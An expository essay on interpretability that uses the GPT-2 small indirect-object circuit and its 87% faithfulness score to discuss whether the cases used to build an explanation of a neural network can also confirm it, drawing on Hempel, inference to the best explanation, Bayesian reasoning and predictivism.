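# Explaining a Neural Network's Behaviour and Confirming Claims About It

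## What it means to explain a network and to confirm a claim about it

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what trained neural networks do. Developers train a network rather than write its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the outputs are good, but it leaves open how those parameters produce the outputs. To find out, researchers run the network on chosen inputs and measure what happens inside. From these cases they build an explanation, which is an account of why the network produced some behaviour in terms of its inputs or internal parts. When asked why anyone should believe the explanation, they often cite the same cases. A 2022 study of a small language model shows how this happens.

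### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied one narrow skill of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that was already tiny by 2022 standards. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In this task, called indirect object identification, Mary is the indirect object (she receives the drink) and John is the subject. The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, drawing names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a short list of common words.

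The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next word, then converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by how far the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the gap averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A gap of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

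GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to a later one, and it "attends" to a word when it draws most of its information from there. To find out which of the 144 heads contribute to the behaviour, the researchers interfered with them. Their less precise method was ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's activity to see how the output changes. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on its typical value, so they replaced it with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes information about which names occur and which of them occurs twice.

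Patching is more selective. The researcher records a component's activity on one input and inserts it while the network runs on another. Wang and colleagues introduced a version, path patching, that tests a single connection. They paired each sentence with a matching sentence containing three different names and ran the model on both. Next they reran the original sentence with one head set to its value from the matching sentence and all other heads frozen, and recorded the input to a later component. In a final run, they changed only that component's input, replacing it with the recorded one. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank, the connection mattered.

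They worked backwards from the output. Near the end of the network, they found three heads that attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction, which they called name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, they computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Using path patching, they then found four heads that steer the name movers away from "John", and traced those four back to heads that detect the repetition of "John". Two more heads make the right answer less likely.

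When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the gap surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backups, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, for a total of 26 heads in seven classes. (The conference page for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28, but the paper lists 26.) They propose that the heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections, like this one, that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour.

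### What the 87% measured

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. For a circuit it is often a share: how much of the behaviour does the circuit reproduce alone? Wang and colleagues replaced all the attention-head activity outside their circuit with the three-name averages and measured the gap again. It had dropped by 0.46. With $F(M)$ for the average gap of the full model and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit,

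$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} \approx 0.87.$$

The 87% is a share of a logit gap, not the percentage of sentences that the circuit completes correctly. The circuit makes "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John", while the whole model makes it 35 times as probable.

The score also has a limited scope. Only attention heads were candidates for removal. The network's other main components are the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. These kept running throughout, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are removed. The prompts came from the same 15 templates used in the search. Random sampling probably made many of the individual sentences new, but they reused the same structures and the same set of names. The score also depends partly on the ablation procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer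 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes in how one ablates can change it considerably.

Wang and colleagues tested more than faithfulness, and their circuit did worse on completeness. They define a complete circuit as one that stays close to the full model when the same heads are removed from both. Removing random heads or whole classes of heads produced only small differences, but a targeted search for large differences found removals that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 (coincidentally also 87% of the original gap). The researchers also built a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, and it was about as faithful as the full circuit.

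### Probes, attribution maps and features

A circuit is one form of explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews several others, and each would account for the Mary-and-John example differently.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's internal activity. For example, researchers could record GPT-2's activity at the last word and train a probe to predict whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that activity. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe only detects correlations.

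An attribution map scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Here it would give one score to "Mary", one to each "John", one to "store" and so on. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly. Others delete or alter parts of the input and measure the effect on the output. The map shows which words mattered, but not how the network used them to produce the output.

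Features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activity as a few active "features" out of many. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and they hope features will be less mixed. They commonly label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied SAEs to the same GPT-2 task, substituting the rewritten activity into the running model and comparing the damage with that from ablation. The researchers suspected that their features for the late layers had missed the heads that lower the right name's score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used SAE features to study the prompts on which the model fails at this task. It reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small,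 which may be consistent with the earlier 99.3% because the older figure counts a success whenever "Mary" outscores "John", even if a third word outscores both.

### Confirmation and discovery

"The name movers attended to Mary" is an explanation of why the model wrote "Mary". "With the other heads ablated, 87% of the gap remains" is a reason to believe that explanation. Such evidence offers confirmation, which here means support that makes a claim more credible than before, rather than the final proof the word suggests in everyday English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) credits David Hume with the underlying point that many rival hypotheses usually remain compatible with everything we know, so evidence can favour a hypothesis without singling it out.

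Interpretability researchers do not always distinguish explaining a network from confirming the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers commonly present hypotheses as conclusions, and ask their field to treat every description of what a component does as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

"Discovery" also causes confusion because it can mean either a stage of research (arriving at a claim one did not hold before) or a result (the established finding). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* defines it as the process or product of successful inquiry. Twentieth-century philosophers drew a related distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone conceives an idea, and the context of justification, in which someone defends it. The GPT-2 paper is divided the same way, with one section on discovering the circuit and another on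 validating it, but the two activities overlapped in practice. The discovery section includes the check that name movers copy names in general, and the researchers found the backup heads while testing whether they had missed anything.

The discovery stage of research on this circuit ended in 2022, but the result is less firmly established. Mechanistic Validity, a website that grades published claims about mechanisms, rates the circuit "causally suggestive" in its *Case Studies*, two grades below the top. It gives this grade because the result depends on the method and because the original study did not test specificity, meaning whether damaging the circuit produces a particular error or just makes the model worse overall. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish findings about mechanisms within a model from findings about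 the world beyond it, and argue that the latter ultimately need evidence from outside interpretability.

### One set of sentences, three claims

Researchers can bring the Mary-and-John sentences forward in support of three claims, which differ a lot in reach.

The narrowest question is about a single output, such as why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary" in a particular sentence. The circuit gives a more limited answer than it seems to. The measurements compare two names, so they help explain why the model preferred "Mary" to "John", but not why it preferred a name to some other word. This omission matters because the model gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average. The 87% is also an average. The circuit might account for much more or much less of the gap between the two names on any particular sentence, and finding out would require ablating and patching on that sentence.

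A broader claim is about how the model behaves in general. Sharkey and colleagues think this focus distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from the older interest in particular decisions. For GPT-2, the claim is that the model finds the indirect object by detecting the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues tested this on sentences outside their templates. If the model relies on repetition, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence used "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The prediction was correct but fairly weak, as the researchers more or less concede, because someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit, and the researchers did not fully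 understand what happens inside the model when it processes them.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used the same patching method to trace a new circuit for a variant in which the indirect object is also repeated. The new circuit contained every component of the old one, but it needed ten more connections to carry information from the second mention of the indirect object, and even then its faithfulness reached only 0.77. So the 2022 circuit's heads carried over to the new sentences better than its connections did.

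The third claim is about the method. Path patching was new, and Wang and colleagues offered their study partly as evidence that one can understand large models mechanistically at all. Others have since leaned on it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) followed the procedure as closely as possible on GPT-2 Medium, a larger sibling, and reports the same circuit there, although the 2022 team's own first look at that model had suggested something more complicated. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used the 26 heads as an answer key for a new automated search: the search picked out nine heads, and all nine were on the list. This speaks well for the search if the list is right. If the list is wrong, the match shows mainly that two ways of patching a network agree with each other. (Networks with random weights,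 or with a mechanism that someone planted on purpose, allow a check against an answer known in advance.)

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A method that often misleads could still have produced a correct explanation of GPT-2, and an explanation of the network's behaviour that is correct for one sentence can be wrong for the next.

The question is whether the same evidence can be used both to build an explanation and to confirm it, or whether cases used to build an explanation lose some or all of their power to support it or the method that produced it. One view in the philosophy of science is that a hypothesis gains support from the facts it explains well. Predictivism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines it, holds that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone fitted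 the theory to it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed a third view, that reusing evidence does no harm so long as the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz place her view among attempts to sort out what is right and wrong in predictivism.

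## The view that explaining well is a way of confirming

If a hypothesis gains support from whatever it explains well, researchers can build an explanation and confirm it with the same cases. Everyday reasoning often works this way. Someone who finds snowshoe tracks concludes that a person on snowshoes walked past. That conclusion explains the tracks, and the tracks are the main, perhaps the only, reason to believe it. The philosopher Carl Hempel called explanations like this self-evidencing.

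This reasoning isn't circular, although it looks it. It would be circular only if the walker also had to serve as evidence that the tracks exist, and nobody needs that evidence, because anyone asking why there are tracks can already see them. Similarly, in the GPT-2 study, backup heads explain why the gap between "Mary" and "John" barely fell when the researchers knocked out the name movers, and the small fall is a reason to believe that there are backup heads.

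### Hempel's symmetry thesis

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises are general laws and statements about the particular circumstances, and its conclusion describes the event to be explained. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the laws must be needed for it to follow, and the premises must be testable and true.

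In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The premises describe the thermometer (a glass tube partly filled with mercury) and the hot water, and state the laws by which glass and mercury expand. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury, so the level drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does, and the level rises.

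If nobody had dipped the thermometer yet, the same argument would be a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and that the difference is "pragmatic", meaning that it depends on whether people already know that the event happened. They inferred that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had its premises in time could have predicted the event. By this standard, "a tyre blew out at high speed" is an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

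The thesis suggests that a fact can support a hypothesis equally well whether it was known before the hypothesis was proposed or discovered afterwards. In the seventeenth century Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air pushes water up a pump, which explained the known fact that pumps cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury only a fourteenth as high, a little under two and a half feet. Torricelli tested this and was right. Both facts follow from his hypothesis in the same way. If support depends only on that logical relation, both count in its favour, even though he devised the hypothesis to account for the pumps.

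That "if" needs a separate defence, and the symmetry between explanation and prediction is only partly right. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but doesn't explain it, since a drop in air pressure causes both. So a good prediction need not be an explanation, and Hempel later conceded that the half of the thesis that says otherwise was open to question. Similarly, an interpretability probe can predict which name GPT-2 is about to write from information that the model doesn't use.

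Hempel continued to defend the other half, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven challenged it with the example of paresis, a disease whose only cause is syphilis. Few people with syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor should predict that a patient with syphilis won't. Yet if the patient does develop it, the syphilis seems to explain why. Hempel replied that a necessary condition isn't enough for an explanation, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain winning a sweepstake, even though nobody can win without one.

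The reply may rescue Hempel's account of explanation, but the example still shows that a fact can support a hypothesis that made it unlikely, provided that the fact would have been even less likely if the hypothesis were false. A doctor who diagnoses paresis can be certain that the patient had syphilis, even though paresis is unlikely in someone with syphilis.

The surviving part of the symmetry thesis is the idea that a hypothesis can bear on the facts it was built to explain in the same way as it bears on facts that nobody has yet observed. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Douglas recommends thinking of explanations as tools for generating new predictions, which is how Torricelli used his, but she doesn't revive the symmetry thesis.

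### Inference to the best explanation

Hempel's thesis is about the form of arguments. The claim that explaining well is a reason to believe a hypothesis goes further, and has been called "inference to the best explanation" since a 1965 paper by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. One starts from a fact, such as the tracks, and considers the hypotheses that would explain it if true. A walker would explain the tracks, but so would a trained monkey on snowshoes or an artist who etched the marks by hand. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter on how scientists interpret experiments, attributes these rivals to the philosopher Peter Lipton. One then compares the explanations. Harman suggested asking which is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and which explains more, but he said little about how to weigh these criteria against each other. If one hypothesis does well enough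 to rule out the rest, one infers that it is true.

Darwin argued this way for natural selection. He thought a false theory could hardly explain so many kinds of fact so satisfactorily, and he defended the method against critics who called it unsafe.

One problem is that the best available explanation may still be a poor one. Another is that a better explanation can be less credible. In *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, Lange (2020) gives the example of the Sun and the Moon, which look almost the same size from Earth because the Sun is about 400 times as wide and about 400 times as far away. A common cause would explain the matching ratios better than coincidence does, but the evidence as a whole favours coincidence. Lange therefore defends a modest version of the view, that an explanation's quality is sometimes one reason among others to believe it.

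Even the modest version faces a dilemma about what "best" means. Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The advice to infer the likeliest explanation is safe but uninformative, because it gives no way to identify that explanation. Inferring the loveliest is more informative advice, but we need a reason to expect the loveliest explanation to be true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought we had none. He argued that explanatory power depends on human interests, and that anyone who became more confident in a hypothesis because of it, beyond what the rules of probability allow, could accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

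Scientists who infer a hypothesis because it explains their result may or may not have compared it with rivals. The chapter on Harman treats this as an empirical question, to be settled case by case. When someone proposes a rival, scientists sometimes show that their design already excluded it, and sometimes admit that they need another experiment. Those are very different positions to be in. On Harman's own account only the first group had a warranted inference, so explaining a result well isn't enough to confirm the explanation until one has some grounds for rejecting the others. (Rivals may also explain the result equally well.)

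### The Bayesian version

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities, which gives the comparison with rivals an exact form. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, Bayes' theorem says

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds on $H$ before the evidence came in. $P(E\mid H)$, called a likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if $H$ were true. So $E$ supports $H$ exactly when $P(E\mid H)$ exceeds $P(E\mid \text{not-}H)$, as long as $H$ wasn't already certain or excluded. Paresis therefore supports a diagnosis of syphilis, because it is improbable given syphilis but has zero probability without it.

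The GPT-2 study's check of whether a head copies names in general supplies realistic numbers for an example. Suppose, roughly in line with what the researchers found, that name movers pass this test with probability 0.95 and all other heads with probability 0.20, and that 3 of the 144 heads are name movers. A researcher picks a head at random and wonders whether it is one. The odds are 3 to 141, or about 2%. The researcher tries one name and the head passes. The odds rise by a factor of 0.95/0.20, which is 4.75, and the probability goes up to about 9%. After passes on four names it would be about 92%, if the four results are independent. (They probably aren't quite. A head that copies "Mary" for some unrelated reason might well copy "Anna" too.)

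Suppose instead that the researcher starts with no hypothesis, tries one name on all 144 heads, notices a head that passes and only then wonders whether it is a name mover. About 2.85 of the 3 name movers should pass, along with about 28 of the other 141 heads. Name movers therefore make up about 9% of the heads that pass, the same figure as before. The result supports the hypothesis equally whether it came after the hypothesis or prompted it. The researcher would go wrong only by forgetting the roughly 28 other heads that pass and concluding that this head must be special because most heads fail.

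This is about the strongest case for a single evidential structure, but it relies on knowing all the probabilities. For a real circuit, nobody knows how probable the results would be if the proposed circuit were wrong, because it could be wrong in many ways that no one has described. Someone who has just built a hypothesis to fit the data is also poorly placed to estimate this, and may overrate how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. These worries lead some philosophers to demand use-novelty, which means that the evidence played no part in constructing the hypothesis.

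The problem of old evidence is a further technical difficulty. Someone who already knows $E$ gives it a probability of 1, so $E$ can't raise the probability of anything. Bayesians commonly reply that one should use the probabilities one would have assigned without knowing $E$. Those are fairly easy to work out for the 144 heads, but much harder for a result that a researcher has been looking at for months.

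### Does explaining add anything to the probabilities?

Bayes' theorem has no term for how well $H$ explains $E$. Lipton and some other defenders of inference to the best explanation think it doesn't need one, because a better explanation will have a higher prior probability or will make the evidence more probable. Lange objects in his 2020 paper that explaining the evidence well is then no longer a separate reason to believe a hypothesis. He adds that two hypotheses can be poor explanations for the same reason, and that this approach would still have to give one a lower prior probability and the other a lower likelihood.

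Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* (2013), argue that explaining has nothing to add. Let $X$ be the proposition that $H$ would explain $E$ if both were true. Their claim is that

$$P(H\mid E\ \&\ X)=P(H\mid E).$$

In their terms, $E$ "screens off" $X$ from $H$, which means that for someone who already knows $E$, learning $X$ does not change how probable $H$ is.

They defend the equation with an example. In a large random sample of people over 50, 30% had been heavy smokers before that age. Among those in the sample who developed lung cancer after 50, the figure was 70%. Joe is over 50 and wasn't in the sample. Knowing only this, one should put the probability that he smoked heavily at about 0.3, and raise it to about 0.7 on learning that he has lung cancer. These figures imply that the cancer is about 5.4 times as probable for heavy smokers as for everyone else.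 Then one learns that if Joe smoked heavily, his smoking would explain his cancer. The probability stays at 0.7, so the fact that smoking would explain the cancer adds no evidence that he smoked beyond the cancer itself.

Critics disagree about how far this extends. According to Roche and Sober's *Explanatoriness and evidence* (2014), McCain and Poston accept the equation for cases like Joe's. Climenhaga does not, and argues that it gives the wrong result in a slightly different smoking case. Roche and Sober reply to this argument in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?* (2017).

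Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, also accepts that $X$ changes nothing once one has the frequencies. But he argues that the frequencies are evidence about Joe because we assume that whatever leads people in the sample to smoke would also lead Joe to smoke. If Joe were an extraterrestrial, the 70% would be no evidence about whether he smokes. The frequency in a group that someone had made up of Joe and known heavy smokers would be no evidence either, although nearly everyone in that group smokes. So judgements about explanation matter earlier, when we decide which frequencies are relevant.

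His other example doesn't involve frequencies. Benjamin Franklin had found that a charged, hollow conductor exerts no electric force on a charged body inside it. Physicists already knew that a hollow shell exerts no gravitational pull on a mass inside it, and that this is because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1767 Joseph Priestley inferred that electric force weakens in the same way. Franklin's result would have supported this hypothesis in any case, because the hypothesis entails it. But Priestley drew additional support from gravity, even though the law of gravity entails nothing about electricity. He could do so by analogy, because a similar result had turned out to have an explanation of this kind.

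Roche and Sober could reply that Priestley had to assume that similar results have similar explanations, and that with suitable background assumptions any fact can become evidence for anything. Lange agrees that Priestley needed the assumption and that rationality alone does not require it. But he rejects as a false dichotomy the choice between explanation mattering in itself and mattering only because of background beliefs, since the background belief can itself be about explanation. He also thinks that nobody can do without such beliefs, because anyone who believes they are seeing an apple already thinks that the apple explains their experience. He presents this last step as one possible account rather than a full argument, and it rests on a contested theory of perception.

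Roche and Sober show that once one has settled how probable $H$ is given $E$, the fact that $H$ would explain $E$ doesn't make $H$ any more probable. A researcher can't count the 87% in favour of the GPT-2 circuit once because the circuit reproduces the gap and again because it explains the gap. Lange shows that people often can't settle the probability without first making judgements about explanations. These conclusions are compatible, and Cabrera, in *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*, likewise argues that one could accept Roche and Sober's claim and still combine Bayesianism with inference to the best explanation.

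Interpretability researchers are in a situation more like Priestley's than Joe's. They have no large random sample of circuits with known functions that would show how often a claim like "this head copies names" is true, so they have to rely partly on analogy. If GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, perhaps a larger GPT-2 model does too. On Lange's view this counts as evidence, but it is only as good as the assumption that the two models work alike, which is itself an interpretability claim that needs support.

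### Explanatory virtues in interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply much of this to mechanistic interpretability. They define explanatory virtues as properties that reliably indicate truth, so by definition there is some reason to believe an explanation that has them. They collect more than a dozen such properties from the philosophy of science and define most of them mathematically.

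Accuracy is $P(x_T\mid H)$, where $H$ is the explanation and $x_T$ is the data the researcher fitted it to. Fruitfulness is $P(x_I\mid H)$, where $x_I$ is data the researcher did not have when making the explanation. Both are likelihoods, and the formulas differ only in which data go into them. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi evidently don't give the two kinds of data equal weight, since they compare accuracy to a model's performance on its training data and fruitfulness to its performance on a held-out test set, and they count fruitfulness, but not accuracy, among the three virtues that matter most for choosing between explanations.

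In the GPT-2 study, the 87% belongs mostly under accuracy, since the sentences came from the templates the researchers used in their search. It fits there only loosely, because a share of a logit gap isn't a probability. The successful prediction that repeating both names would cause the model to make errors belongs under fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit analysis as strong on accuracy and poor on fruitfulness, which seems a little harsh on this study.

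Another of their favoured virtues is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has it when no small change would improve the value of

$$\log P(x_T\mid H)-k(H),$$

where $k$ measures how complex the explanation is. Adding a part has to improve the fit by enough to pay for the added complexity. The GPT-2 circuit does badly on this test if one looks only at the faithfulness score, because the researchers' simpler circuit, which leaves out the backup heads, was about as faithful.

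But the simpler circuit is wrong about the model. Without backups, knocking out the name movers should destroy most of the gap, and in GPT-2 it did not. If the knock-out results are added to the data, the larger circuit may well rank higher. This is a difficulty for the idea that virtues indicate truth, because simplicity and good fit favoured the less accurate account until someone ran an experiment for which the two accounts predicted different results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue at length that their virtues indicate truth, but refer readers to philosophical work on the subject. Van Fraassen's doubt therefore carries over to interpretability, where it is unclear why a trained network should be simple in the ways that people find satisfying.

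They also describe an explanation that fits perfectly but is no good, which is a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input. The record is accurate, precise and falsifiable, and it traces the causes step by step. But it is as complicated as the network itself, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. In Bayesian terms, it gives the output a probability of 1, which no other hypothesis can exceed. A hypothesis can therefore have the highest possible likelihood without being a useful explanation.

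Compact proofs, a method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi single out as promising, connect explaining and confirming much more closely. Researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. Brute force can also produce such a guarantee, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation that captures how the network works allows a shorter proof with a tighter guarantee, so the same proof reflects both the understanding that the explanation gives and the evidence for it. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models this way.

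### An explanation as a hypothesis plus its evidence

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes building confirmation into the definition of explanation. It defines an explanation as a hypothesis about what a part of a model does, together with evidence verifying that the hypothesis is accurate. An attribution map is not an explanation under this definition because it contains no claim about how the model behaves, though it could serve as evidence for such a claim.

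One of Merry and colleagues' examples is a part of a medical model that computes risk from age as $f(\text{age})=\beta_1(\text{age}-50)^2+\beta_0$, with $\beta_1$ positive. The hypothesis is that risk follows a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence is a short derivation showing that the slope is zero at 50 and the curve bends upwards. The same derivation shows that the claim is true and why it has to be, so explaining is hard to separate from confirming here. They admit that this works only for small or simple parts of a model. For anything bigger, researchers have to use experiments such as ablation, which can show that a hypothesis is consistent with what the model did but not that it must hold.

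Merry and colleagues' definition requires both explaining and confirming, but they deliberately keep the two separate. A patient can understand the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate without being able to follow the clinical trials, which a pharmacologist can check. They also explain a real model, PREDICT, which about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease from 12 factors. They drafted the explanation with generative AI tools and then checked it by hand against the publications on the model. They consider this legitimate because their framework allows an explanation to come from any source, as long as people can verify it.

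This view also has a problem that Hempel and Oppenheim foresaw. They considered requiring only that the premises of an explanation be well confirmed, but decided that the premises must be true. Under the weaker requirement, an account could be a correct explanation for years and then stop being one when new evidence turned up, whereas we would naturally say that it had never been correct. Merry and colleagues do want the hypothesis to be accurate, but they let the intended audience decide what counts as adequate verification. An audience that was satisfied with the GPT-2 circuit's 87% score in 2022, and then learned in 2024 how much such scores depend on the details of ablation, might have to say that it had an explanation and lost it. If the premises must be true, the new evidence changed only the audience's confidence, not whether the explanation was correct.

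The definition also leaves open whether the evidence can be the same cases that suggested the hypothesis. This matters little for PREDICT, because researchers can check the hypothesis against a published formula. A circuit in a language model has no such formula, so the answer could determine whether the researchers have verified anything.

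## The view that confirmation needs evidence not used to build the explanation

A researcher who keeps adjusting a hypothesis to fit the data will probably end up with one that fits, even if it is false. Predictivists conclude that fitting those data supports a hypothesis less than fitting data the researcher didn't use to build it. The idea goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill, who debated the matter with him, thought that such successes mainly impress "the ignorant vulgar".

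Karl Popper worried about theories that can explain anything. He thought followers of Marx and Freud could always adjust their explanations after the event, so no event could count against their theories. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation Post Hoc Monsters and Novel Predictions*, quotes a similar complaint from the philosopher John Worrall, that any core idea can be worked into a system that has the right consequences. If those consequences were all that mattered, Worrall argues, evidence could never favour one core idea over another.

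Circuits are easy to adjust in this way. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher can choose from $2^{144}$, or about $2\times10^{43}$, sets of heads.

### Discovery and justification

The distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification separates finding a claim from defending it. It resembles an early version of predictivism, but it doesn't require the two activities to use different evidence. A scientist who finds a pattern in some data and then cites the same data to defend it has done both.

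The distinction between discovering a theory and evaluating it counts against predictivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how someone discovered a theory isn't supposed to matter when others evaluate it. Whether a scientist used a particular result to build the theory is part of how it was discovered, so it shouldn't matter either. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin similarly objected that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions seem to have no bearing on how credible the theory is.

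Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, illustrate the opposite intuition with a story about three scientists. One makes a prediction, tests it and is right. Another collects evidence and then changes her theory to fit it. The third secretly collects evidence, fits her theory to it, and then publicly predicts the result she has already seen. Most people would call the third scientist dishonest, and not only about when she collected the evidence. Yet if accommodation, which means fitting a hypothesis to evidence used to construct it, gives as much support as prediction does, she lied only about the timing, which is incidental.

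### From new facts to unused facts

Popper counted a prediction in a theory's favour only if nobody knew the result when the theorist constructed the theory, or if people expected a different result. This makes support depend implausibly on dates. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had long known about. On the usual account, Einstein didn't use the drift to construct the theory, so it seems absurd to discount it because astronomers had already measured it.

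In the 1970s and early 1980s, philosophers therefore replaced newness in time with use-novelty, which allows old evidence to confirm a theory if it was not used to build that theory. Douglas and Magnus point out that it is fairly easy to establish when someone made a measurement, but much harder to establish whether a theorist used it. Historians disagree even about whether Einstein used Mercury's orbit to build general relativity.

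The most extreme form of the view is that evidence gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued that such evidence "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson replied that this confuses an experiment with its outcome. Once the hypothesis is fixed, a given outcome either contradicts it or doesn't, with no chance involved. But the experiment could well have had a different outcome.

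Howson also gave a counterexample in which someone estimates the proportion of black tickets in an urn by drawing tickets and putting each one back. If 600 of 1,000 draws are black, the hypothesis that between 57% and 63% of the tickets are black is very well supported, even though the person built it entirely from those draws.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that the extreme view has an absurd consequence. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted a long series of results, and a scientist then modifies it to fit one more. On the extreme view, the new hypothesis would have no support, because the scientist designed it to fit all the results, while the old, less adequate hypothesis would keep all of its support. Mayo also rejects the extreme view, because a hypothesis built from data can still have passed a demanding test.

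### Worrall's rule against double counting

Worrall's own account gives a limited role to evidence used to build an explanation. A general theory often leaves some quantities unspecified. The wave theory of light, for instance, describes light as a periodic disturbance in an elastic medium, but it doesn't give the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. One can calculate that wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands that appears when the light passes through two slits.

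With this wavelength filled in, the wave theory fits the bands very well. But a different pattern would have led to a different wavelength, so the bands give no reason to believe the wave theory. They support this wavelength only if one already has other grounds for accepting the theory. In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl (2016) state the rule that data used to fix a free parameter support the resulting version of a theory over versions that fit less well, but don't support the theory itself.

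They illustrate it with two models of how a quantity $z$ depends on $x$ and $y$:

$$A:\; z=ax+by+c \qquad\qquad B:\; z=dx+ey^2+f.$$

Each model has three free parameters, so three measurements are enough to determine them. The fitted equations are $z=-2x+4y$ for model A and $z=-\tfrac{6}{7}x+\tfrac{4}{7}y^2+\tfrac{32}{7}$ for model B.

| $x$ | $y$ | Measured $z$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
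| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 11.1 |

Both models fit the first three measurements perfectly, so those measurements give no reason to prefer either. The fourth, which was not used to set the parameters, agrees with model A but not with model B. Neither model allows for measurement error, so this refutes model B.

Howson's urn is compatible with this rule. Assuming the urn works as described, with the same chance of black on every draw, the draws support a particular proportion of black tickets, but they don't show that the urn works that way.

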